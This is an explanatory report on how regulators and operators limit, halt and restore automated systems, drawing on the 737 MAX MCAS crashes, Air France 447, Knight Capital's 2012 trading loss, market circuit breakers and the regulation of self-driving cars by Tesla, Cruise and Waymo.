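The evening before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated 12 times on the same aircraft with a different crew. An engineer had just installed a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain cut off the electric trim with a pair of switches. When he turned it back on, the nose-down movements resumed, so he switched it off for good and flew on to Jakarta. His report didn't mention the switches or the stall warning, which had sounded throughout the flight. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed.

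On that last flight, the captain kept control for several minutes by trimming against MCAS. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force needed on the column passed 100 pounds, above the 75-pound regulatory limit. KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) calls Boeing the catalyst of a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors.

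The FAA's first response left MCAS's authority unchanged. On 7 November 2018 it issued a directive that did not mention MCAS but ordered airlines to tell crews to use the cutoff switches if the stabiliser ran away. Boeing told airlines about MCAS three days later. By December an FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and allowed flights to continue, and Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. The FAA's head of aviation safety later defended the decision to let flights continue by saying "Pilots are part of the system".

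Fifteen crashes over decades and across a much larger fleet would mean a small risk in any few months, which may be why waiting seemed tolerable. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months after the analysis. Its crew did use the cutoff switches but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. As with the Patriot launchers on standby, people had to work around an automatic function that was still on.

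### The return with less authority

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and wreckage linked the two crashes. It was the last aviation regulator to do so. The grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020. The European Union's aviation regulator soon widened its review from MCAS to the entire flight control system, according to its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

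To return to service, each aircraft needed new software and its pilots needed new training. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive and made the changes to the aircraft compulsory for US operators. The main conditions were:

- **Two sensors.** MCAS does not act on the angle readings if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **One activation.** MCAS acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilot's trim switch no longer resets it.
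- **A bound on the total.** The software stops moving the stabiliser while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.
- **Training.** Pilots learn about MCAS and, according to Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020), practise responding to its failures in a simulator.

MCAS therefore came back with less authority than it had in 2018. The FAA also dropped the assumption behind the old safety case and required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, in the trade publication Leeham News, remarks on how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless, which makes the original omissions harder to excuse.

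Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the software can only switch MCAS off. This is safe because a pilot is already flying whenever MCAS operates, and the aircraft can fly without it. Switching off an autopilot is different because the pilot has to take over the flying.

### Air France 447

The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report on Air France Flight 447 in 2012. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and their readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was on his rest break, so one of the two co-pilots took manual control at 35,000 feet.

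He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The stall warning made recovery harder. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

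It made sense for the autopilot to disconnect, because with false airspeed data it might have caused a stall. But disconnecting has its own risks. It creates the situation Bainbridge warned about, in which someone must take over suddenly when something has already failed. The A330's crew also had no reliable airspeed data, and the aircraft's behaviour changed at the same moment because the stall protection was gone.

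The co-pilots had to take over at high altitude, where they had no training in flying by hand. They would have had few chances to learn on the job, because aircraft need automatic altitude control to fly with standard spacing between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. (The Lion Air crew that lost its autopilot the night before the crash stayed at 28,000 feet.)

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which airliners of the same family had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and none of them crashed. Disconnection was therefore usually survivable, but as with MCAS, safety depended on the crew. A gentler handover might have kept pitch and thrust steady for a while and shown the crew which data had failed. Setting a known pitch and thrust is already the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the aircraft had been flying steadily until the co-pilot pulled up. Kahn and colleagues compare how Airbus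 and Boeing divide control between pilots and software, and conclude that the two approaches carry different risks and neither is necessarily best.

### Practice at flying by hand

After Air France 447, the BEA recommended requiring pilots to regularly practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. In January 2013, after seeing an increase in manual handling errors, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as low workload. The European regulator gave similar advice that year.

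This advice was not binding. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for checking whether airline pilots kept up their manual flying skills. The FAA's training rule of November 2013 went further than the advice by requiring simulator practice in full stalls and in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed, the two problems that the A330's crew faced. US airlines had until March 2019 to comply, almost ten years after the crash.

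Simulator practice is limited because pilots who know a stall exercise is coming are not surprised by it. Hand-flying on ordinary flights maintains basic skills but seldom involves a stall or a failed instrument, so pilots need both kinds of practice.

### The safety record

US airline data give some support to the objection that automation has made flying much safer, and that two crashes of one model should not count for much against it. The House committee cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, and there were between 10.5 and 11 million commercial flights a year in the country.

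Automation probably accounts for part of the improvement. Systems that warn pilots about terrain and nearby aircraft address causes of some of the worst past accidents. But engines, training, air traffic control and incident reporting also improved over the same period, so the totals don't show how much automation contributed. They also exclude both MAX crashes because neither airline was American.

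Even a perfect fleet record would have been little evidence of MCAS's safety, because the system was new to airliners in 2017 and the version with the 2.5-degree limit had no prior airline service. Regulators sometimes extend permission in stages as a record builds, as they did for long overwater flights by twin-engine aircraft, but Boeing increased MCAS's authority before the system had flown with passengers. The House committee argues that the industry's good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA was still telling foreign regulators that US airlines had suffered one fatality in 90 million flights.

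## What have trading halts shown about stopping fast automation?

On 1 August 2012, a fault in one program cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a US securities firm that handled about a tenth of the country's trading in listed shares. The program made 4 million trades in roughly 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It could make about 15,000 trades in the ten seconds the Lion Air captain took to use his trim switch. Nobody can review trades at that speed, so firms and exchanges depend on automatic stops.

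*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The reused flag

The program was a router named SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Until 2003, Knight used a function in SMARS called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight left Power Peg on the servers after that. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was full. This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

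In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Over several days, technicians installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The flag then activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

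Knight had a chance to catch this before the market opened. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read. Even to someone who read them, the error may have sounded harmless, because Knight no longer used Power Peg.

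When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares Knight's customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. The 4 million trades, in 154 stocks, came from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

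### Why a $2 million limit stopped nothing

The unwanted positions built up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million on its total positions, bought and sold. By the end Knight had unwanted positions of $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew steadily over the 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, they passed the limit after

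$$2{,}700 \times \frac{2}{6{,}650} \approx 0.8 \text{ seconds.}$$

The real growth was surely uneven, but the account must have passed its limit almost at once. Trading continued because Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff were supposed to watch the limit themselves, but their monitoring tool did not display it. The tool also sent no automatic alerts, showed positions only after the trades had happened, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

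Even so, senior staff noticed at the opening that the account was filling up. Knight spent the 45 minutes working out where the orders were coming from and how to stop them, which was harder because the account mixed positions from several sources.

An automatic limit as low as $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business at a firm of Knight's size, but the exact figure hardly mattered. Assuming the same steady growth, a connected limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

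Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also checked orders before they reached SMARS, but had too few checks on the orders SMARS sent out. One control capped the price of each order, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, as the 212 were. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Because SMARS was supposed to split orders, this check would have to compare numbers of shares, and it would have caught the fault whatever the orders' prices.

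### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. As with the Patriot launchers on standby, a precaution changed what a familiar signal did.

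The old version had been safe only while no order carried the flag. When the engineers removed the new code but left the flag in use, they created a combination Knight had not run before that morning. Their choice seemed reasonable because undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault.

Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market without first diagnosing the fault, but it had no procedure for doing so. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have been disruptive, since the router carried at least 1% of all US trading in listed shares. It would not have undone any trades, so Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the positions it had accumulated by then.

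### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect the following July. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, who must have:

- Automatic limits that block an order before it leaves the firm if it would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adds finer limits by sector or security where appropriate.
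- Automatic checks that block orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
- A written description of these controls, a review of them at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive that they comply.

In Knight's reviews, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive also signed a defective certificate, not noticing that a drafting error made it say only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

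Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

The 2012 failure led to a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Firms still struggle with the rule's requirements. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists common failings in *Market Access Rule*, part of its guidance for 2026. Some firms set limits that make no sense for their business. Some raise a limit during the day without adequate procedures for approving the change or restoring the old limit. These firms can end up giving their software more authority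 permanently when they meant the increase to be temporary.

### Stopping one firm or pausing everyone

The market access rule stops one firm's orders while everyone else goes on trading. This was the right kind of stop for Knight because the fault was in its own systems. A market-wide pause would also have interrupted Knight's losses, but it would have stopped every other investor from trading, and the router would have started again when the market reopened unless someone had fixed it.

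Market prices were also an unreliable sign of the fault. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. The SEC reported no effect on that scale in the other 79. A rule based only on prices could have missed about half the stocks in which Knight was making unwanted trades.

A general pause is better suited to trouble that no single firm can end, such as many programs reacting to one another.

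### The flash crash and the price bands

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. Most securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but 14% fell further, some to a single cent.

A joint inquiry by the SEC and the US futures regulator traced the start of the fall to one large investor's program for selling stock-index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes high-frequency traders as using software that places orders within tiny fractions of a second. These traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other researchers dispute how much that one seller was to blame.

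US exchanges already had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. It did not halt trading because the Dow had not fallen 10%, the first trigger. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), that trigger also stopped applying at 2:30 each afternoon, so even a 10% fall after that would not have halted trading. At about 2:45, software at CME, the main US futures exchange, did pause one futures contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, but one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it.

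Regulators then added stops for individual stocks. The current system, which the SEC first approved in 2012, limits each stock to a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band for most of the day is 5% either way for larger companies' shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares at $3 or less. A large company's share that has averaged $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

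When a stock reaches the edge of its price band, it enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds before any pause in trading. During that time, another trader can accept the order at the edge or its owner can cancel it. If neither happens, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. There were 97,195 limit states in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, so only about 11% of limit states led to a pause, and the rest ended within 15 seconds. The figures can't show how many of those prices would have recovered without any band, but they do show that a brief hold can prevent a longer stop for most stocks.

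### Where to set the trigger for a whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker dates from 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. Exchanges have since changed the triggers repeatedly, usually after an event made the old ones look wrong.

The exchanges first set the triggers in index points. A fall of 250 points, then 12% of the index, would halt trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would halt it for two. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of it. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. The lower trigger was then about 5.4% of the index, but by October further gains in the market had reduced it to 4.5%.

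On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell far enough to trigger a 30-minute trading halt. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points, which hit the second trigger and closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign that the market had been short of buyers before the first halt. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The staff thought the triggers were too low and too close together, and that investors may have sold after the first halt because a second one would close the market.

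The exchanges then changed to percentages, and in 1998 set them at 10%, 20% and 30%. Those levels looked too high after the flash crash, and in 2012 the exchanges adopted the present ones, which are based on how far the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

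### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% trigger halted US share trading four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges and FINRA formed the MWCB Working Group at the SEC's request, with advisers from trading firms and fund managers. The group concluded that the halts had worked as designed and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures were the weak point because CME halted trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute,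 and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. The group compared the four days with January 2020 and with other days in the turbulent period from late February to the start of May. It measured how much quoted prices moved from second to second, how many shares traded in the auctions that reopened each stock, and how many shares traders offered at the best prices. Price movements were unusually large on the four days and subsided soon after trading reopened. They fell to near the level of the other turbulent days according to one passage of the report, but to near January's level according to another.

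This comparison does not include similar days on which the market fell 7% and kept trading. It needs them as a control because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. The group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have steadied by 10 a.m. even without a halt. The 18 March halt is a better test because it came in the middle of the day, but it is only one case. The group's members also run the circuit breaker or trade under it, though they published the figures needed to question their conclusion.

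Some of those figures are less reassuring. Trading after the halts relied more on a few firms. The five most active usually took a larger share of the reopening auctions than of normal opening auctions. Many stocks hit their price bands soon after the reopening, especially on 16 March, when the halt came before most large stocks had opened. Most of these stocks were rising, which is consistent with a recovery but also with too few sellers. On all four days, the index fell further after the halt than before it. This does not mean the halts failed, because they are meant to give people time to react, and investors who have thought about bad news may still want to sell.

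### Whether a trigger attracts selling

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early as prices approach the trigger, pushing the market into it. This can happen without panic. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can't reduce the debt by selling them while the market is shut, so it makes sense to sell beforehand.

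The usual example is China's circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as losses neared 7%, and recommended raising the first US trigger to 10%.

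The MWCB Working Group rejected that advice. It pointed out that the index kept falling past 7% on all four days in March 2020, which suggested that the trigger was not pulling prices toward it. This is a poor test, because a magnet effect would show up as faster selling before the trigger. 16 March can't be used to look for that, since the index crossed 7% one second after the opening. The group's better evidence is from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. Including the slow fall on 18 March, there are about two useful cases.

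The US and Chinese results may both be right. China's second trigger was only two percentage points below its first, and it shut the market until the next day. SEC staff had identified the same two features as possible causes of the selling in October 1997. The 7% US trigger halts trading for only 15 minutes, and the next trigger is six percentage points lower, so investors have much less reason to sell quickly. China's shares were also falling for other reasons, and two days of data are too few to separate those effects from the rule's with confidence. The 20% US trigger also closes the market for the day, but the Working Group drew no conclusion about whether it would encourage selling.

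### New limits for overnight trading

The price bands did not change in substance in 2025, but they were due to cover new hours at the end of 2026. Several US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, which made up only 0.8% of US trading in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts expected the small number of buyers and sellers to cause wider gaps between buying and selling prices and larger short-term price moves.

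In August, the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for these hours. For most shares, the lower band is 20% below the day's closing price or the 7:45 p.m. price, whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. A share that closed at $50 and rose to $60 by 7:45 could trade between $40 and $72. Reaching a band does not trigger a pause, but the stock's home exchange can halt it for the rest of the night. The exchanges took the 20% figure from the private venues and will propose a permanent system once they have data from their own overnight trading.

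The longer hours would also have weakened the market-wide circuit breaker, even with its text unchanged. A 20% fall halts trading "for the remainder of the trading day", which used to mean until 4 a.m. because no exchange opened earlier. *SR-PEARL-2026-39* (2026), a rule filing by the exchange MIAX Pearl, explains that the same words would now let trading resume at 9 p.m. A market that shut at 2 p.m. after such a fall could have reopened seven hours later, when few large institutions were trading. MIAX Pearl therefore wrote the 4 a.m. time into its rule and expected the other exchanges to do the same.

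## Why did regulators restrict self-driving cars, and what had to change?

A self-driving car can cause harm while coming to a stop, whereas a broker can stop a trading program by refusing its next order. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet while pulling over after a collision. Three weeks later, California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi's operator, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

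Cruise ran a driverless service, in which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, software steers and controls the speed, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and remains responsible. This is supervisory control, so regulators have to judge the person's attention as well as the software.

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

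The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it hit emergency vehicles. It published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. They excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

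For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those 59. In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though these drivers had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention.

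A sample of crashes can't show how often Autopilot's users stop watching the road, or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla's data couldn't show this either, because its cars mostly reported crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore relied partly on comparing designs, and found that Tesla, unlike its competitors, combined weak driver monitoring with software that would operate in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot's steering function, Autosteer, also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched itself off, which discouraged them from staying involved in the driving.

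Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and updated their software remotely. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened*, the update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Other drivers could still use Autosteer away from those highways. A hard limit on where Autosteer could operate would have depended less on drivers heeding warnings.

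NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it cited 20 crashes of cars that had received the update and said that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA also tested cars with the camera covered and could not find that the update had changed when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures only installation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had reached a decision.

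The same difficulty arose with Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation into whether the software detects poor visibility and warns the driver. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla has an update for the problem, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes in question, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

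Better warnings don't help when a car has no driver to respond to them. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

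The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such an impact to avoid blocking traffic. The car moved forward at up to about 7 mph, dragging the woman, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that a collision had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

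The first impact alone would have been weak grounds for suspending Cruise, because a human driver had thrown the woman into the car's path. But Cruise was responsible for the second movement, when its car pulled over with her underneath. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but only if the car can confirm that nobody is underneath it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so they would stay still after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fault had been the only problem, a software update and a short pause might have been enough.

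### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video to several regulators but that poor internet connections probably interfered. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, planning instead to rely on the video to show it.

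The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The misrepresentation made the safety problem harder to fix. A regulator who lets a company keep operating while it corrects a fault relies on the company's description of the fault, and the DMV no longer had reason to trust Cruise's.

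Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise intended to deceive them. But Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

The suspension applied only in California, and Cruise could still test there with a driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. It brought some cars back in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but never resumed its commercial driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition, and moved the work into driver assistance.

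### California's permit stages

California adopted new rules in April 2026. As the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, a company must begin with a safety driver and test without one before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. For ordinary cars the stages are:

| Stage | Who supervises | Main evidence needed to enter |
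|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the car | A qualified driver and a training programme |
| Driverless testing | Trained remote staff | 50,000 test miles with a driver |
| Commercial deployment | Trained remote staff | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, and a safety case |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company operates it are safe. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to submit data on its collisions, hard braking and any cars that became stuck. The company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

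A company needs further approval to operate in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or at speeds more than 15 mph above its current limit. For ordinary cars, this normally takes another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A company's authority is thus limited in several ways at once, and a permit for city streets does not cover freeways.

The mileage requirements would miss many dangerous faults. Even at the highest rate in Cruise's estimate, one dangerous collision per 10 million miles, 50,000 miles of testing would have had only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the fault. Showing that a fleet has a low death rate takes far more miles. In late 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or 50,000 miles roughly every four hours. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case. The California DMV must decide whether the remaining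 risk is "unreasonable", and its approval test sets no numerical threshold.

The new rules make it easier for the DMV to withdraw part of a company's authority. The DMV can cut the company's fleet, area or hours, or require it to put a test driver back in the car. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV can now order such a reduction.

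The DMV must usually give 30 days' notice before a full suspension. The grounds include submitting misleading information, failing to answer the department's questions and posing an unreasonable risk. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information, uses automated functions it did not disclose or creates an imminent hazard. An open federal recall of the driving software also allows an immediate suspension, but only for the affected cars. The company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force while it waits.

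The requirements for lifting a permit suspension are vaguer than those for getting a permit in the first place. The company has to describe how it has dealt with the problem and satisfy the DMV, but the rules set no mileage or minimum period of trouble-free testing. The DMV can therefore ask for evidence that suits the fault, but how demanding it is depends on how sceptical its officials are.

### Waymo's school bus recall

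Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has mostly corrected faults while its cars stayed in service. Because it owns its fleet, it can update every car without waiting for individual owners to act.

In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The US regulator NHTSA began investigating in October after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo. NHTSA reasoned that earlier cases were likely, given how much Waymo's fleet drove. Texas officials then counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for a bus, but some then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop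 arm was still out.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. Austin's school district had meanwhile reported five more incidents in November, which it said came after software updates. It asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes the dispute. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

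NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. The update therefore did not solve the problem, but it may have had some effect. People were looking harder for violations by then, and Waymo's cars may have been driving near buses more often. A rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be more informative, but NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, according to the blog Bot Mutiny. Waymo says it has had no citations for school bus violations since March.

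### Floods and freeways

Two later recalls combined a software fix with a temporary loss of authority. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but still drove into the water. Waymo temporarily suspended service in the city and limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics (2026). It applied an interim remedy to every affected car while it worked on better safeguards.

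In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026) reported at least 13 incidents, in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. One cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

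The freeway restriction protected people more than a promise of better software would have, because it removed the cars from the conditions in which they failed and took effect before anyone knew whether the fix would work. Austin's schools had asked for a comparable step for school buses. It would not have covered every bus on every street, but it would have reduced encounters between the cars and buses at the busiest times.

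### What Waymo's crash comparison can establish

Waymo defends continued service by pointing to its overall safety record. In December 2025 it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This matches the 92% reduction that Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, reported in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

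The researchers counted Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from federally required reports. They divided the count by miles driven and compared this rate with one for human drivers in the same places, based on police records and mileage estimates. To make the comparison fairer, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most and adjusted for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. They estimated that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The second estimate is less certain because such crashes are rare.

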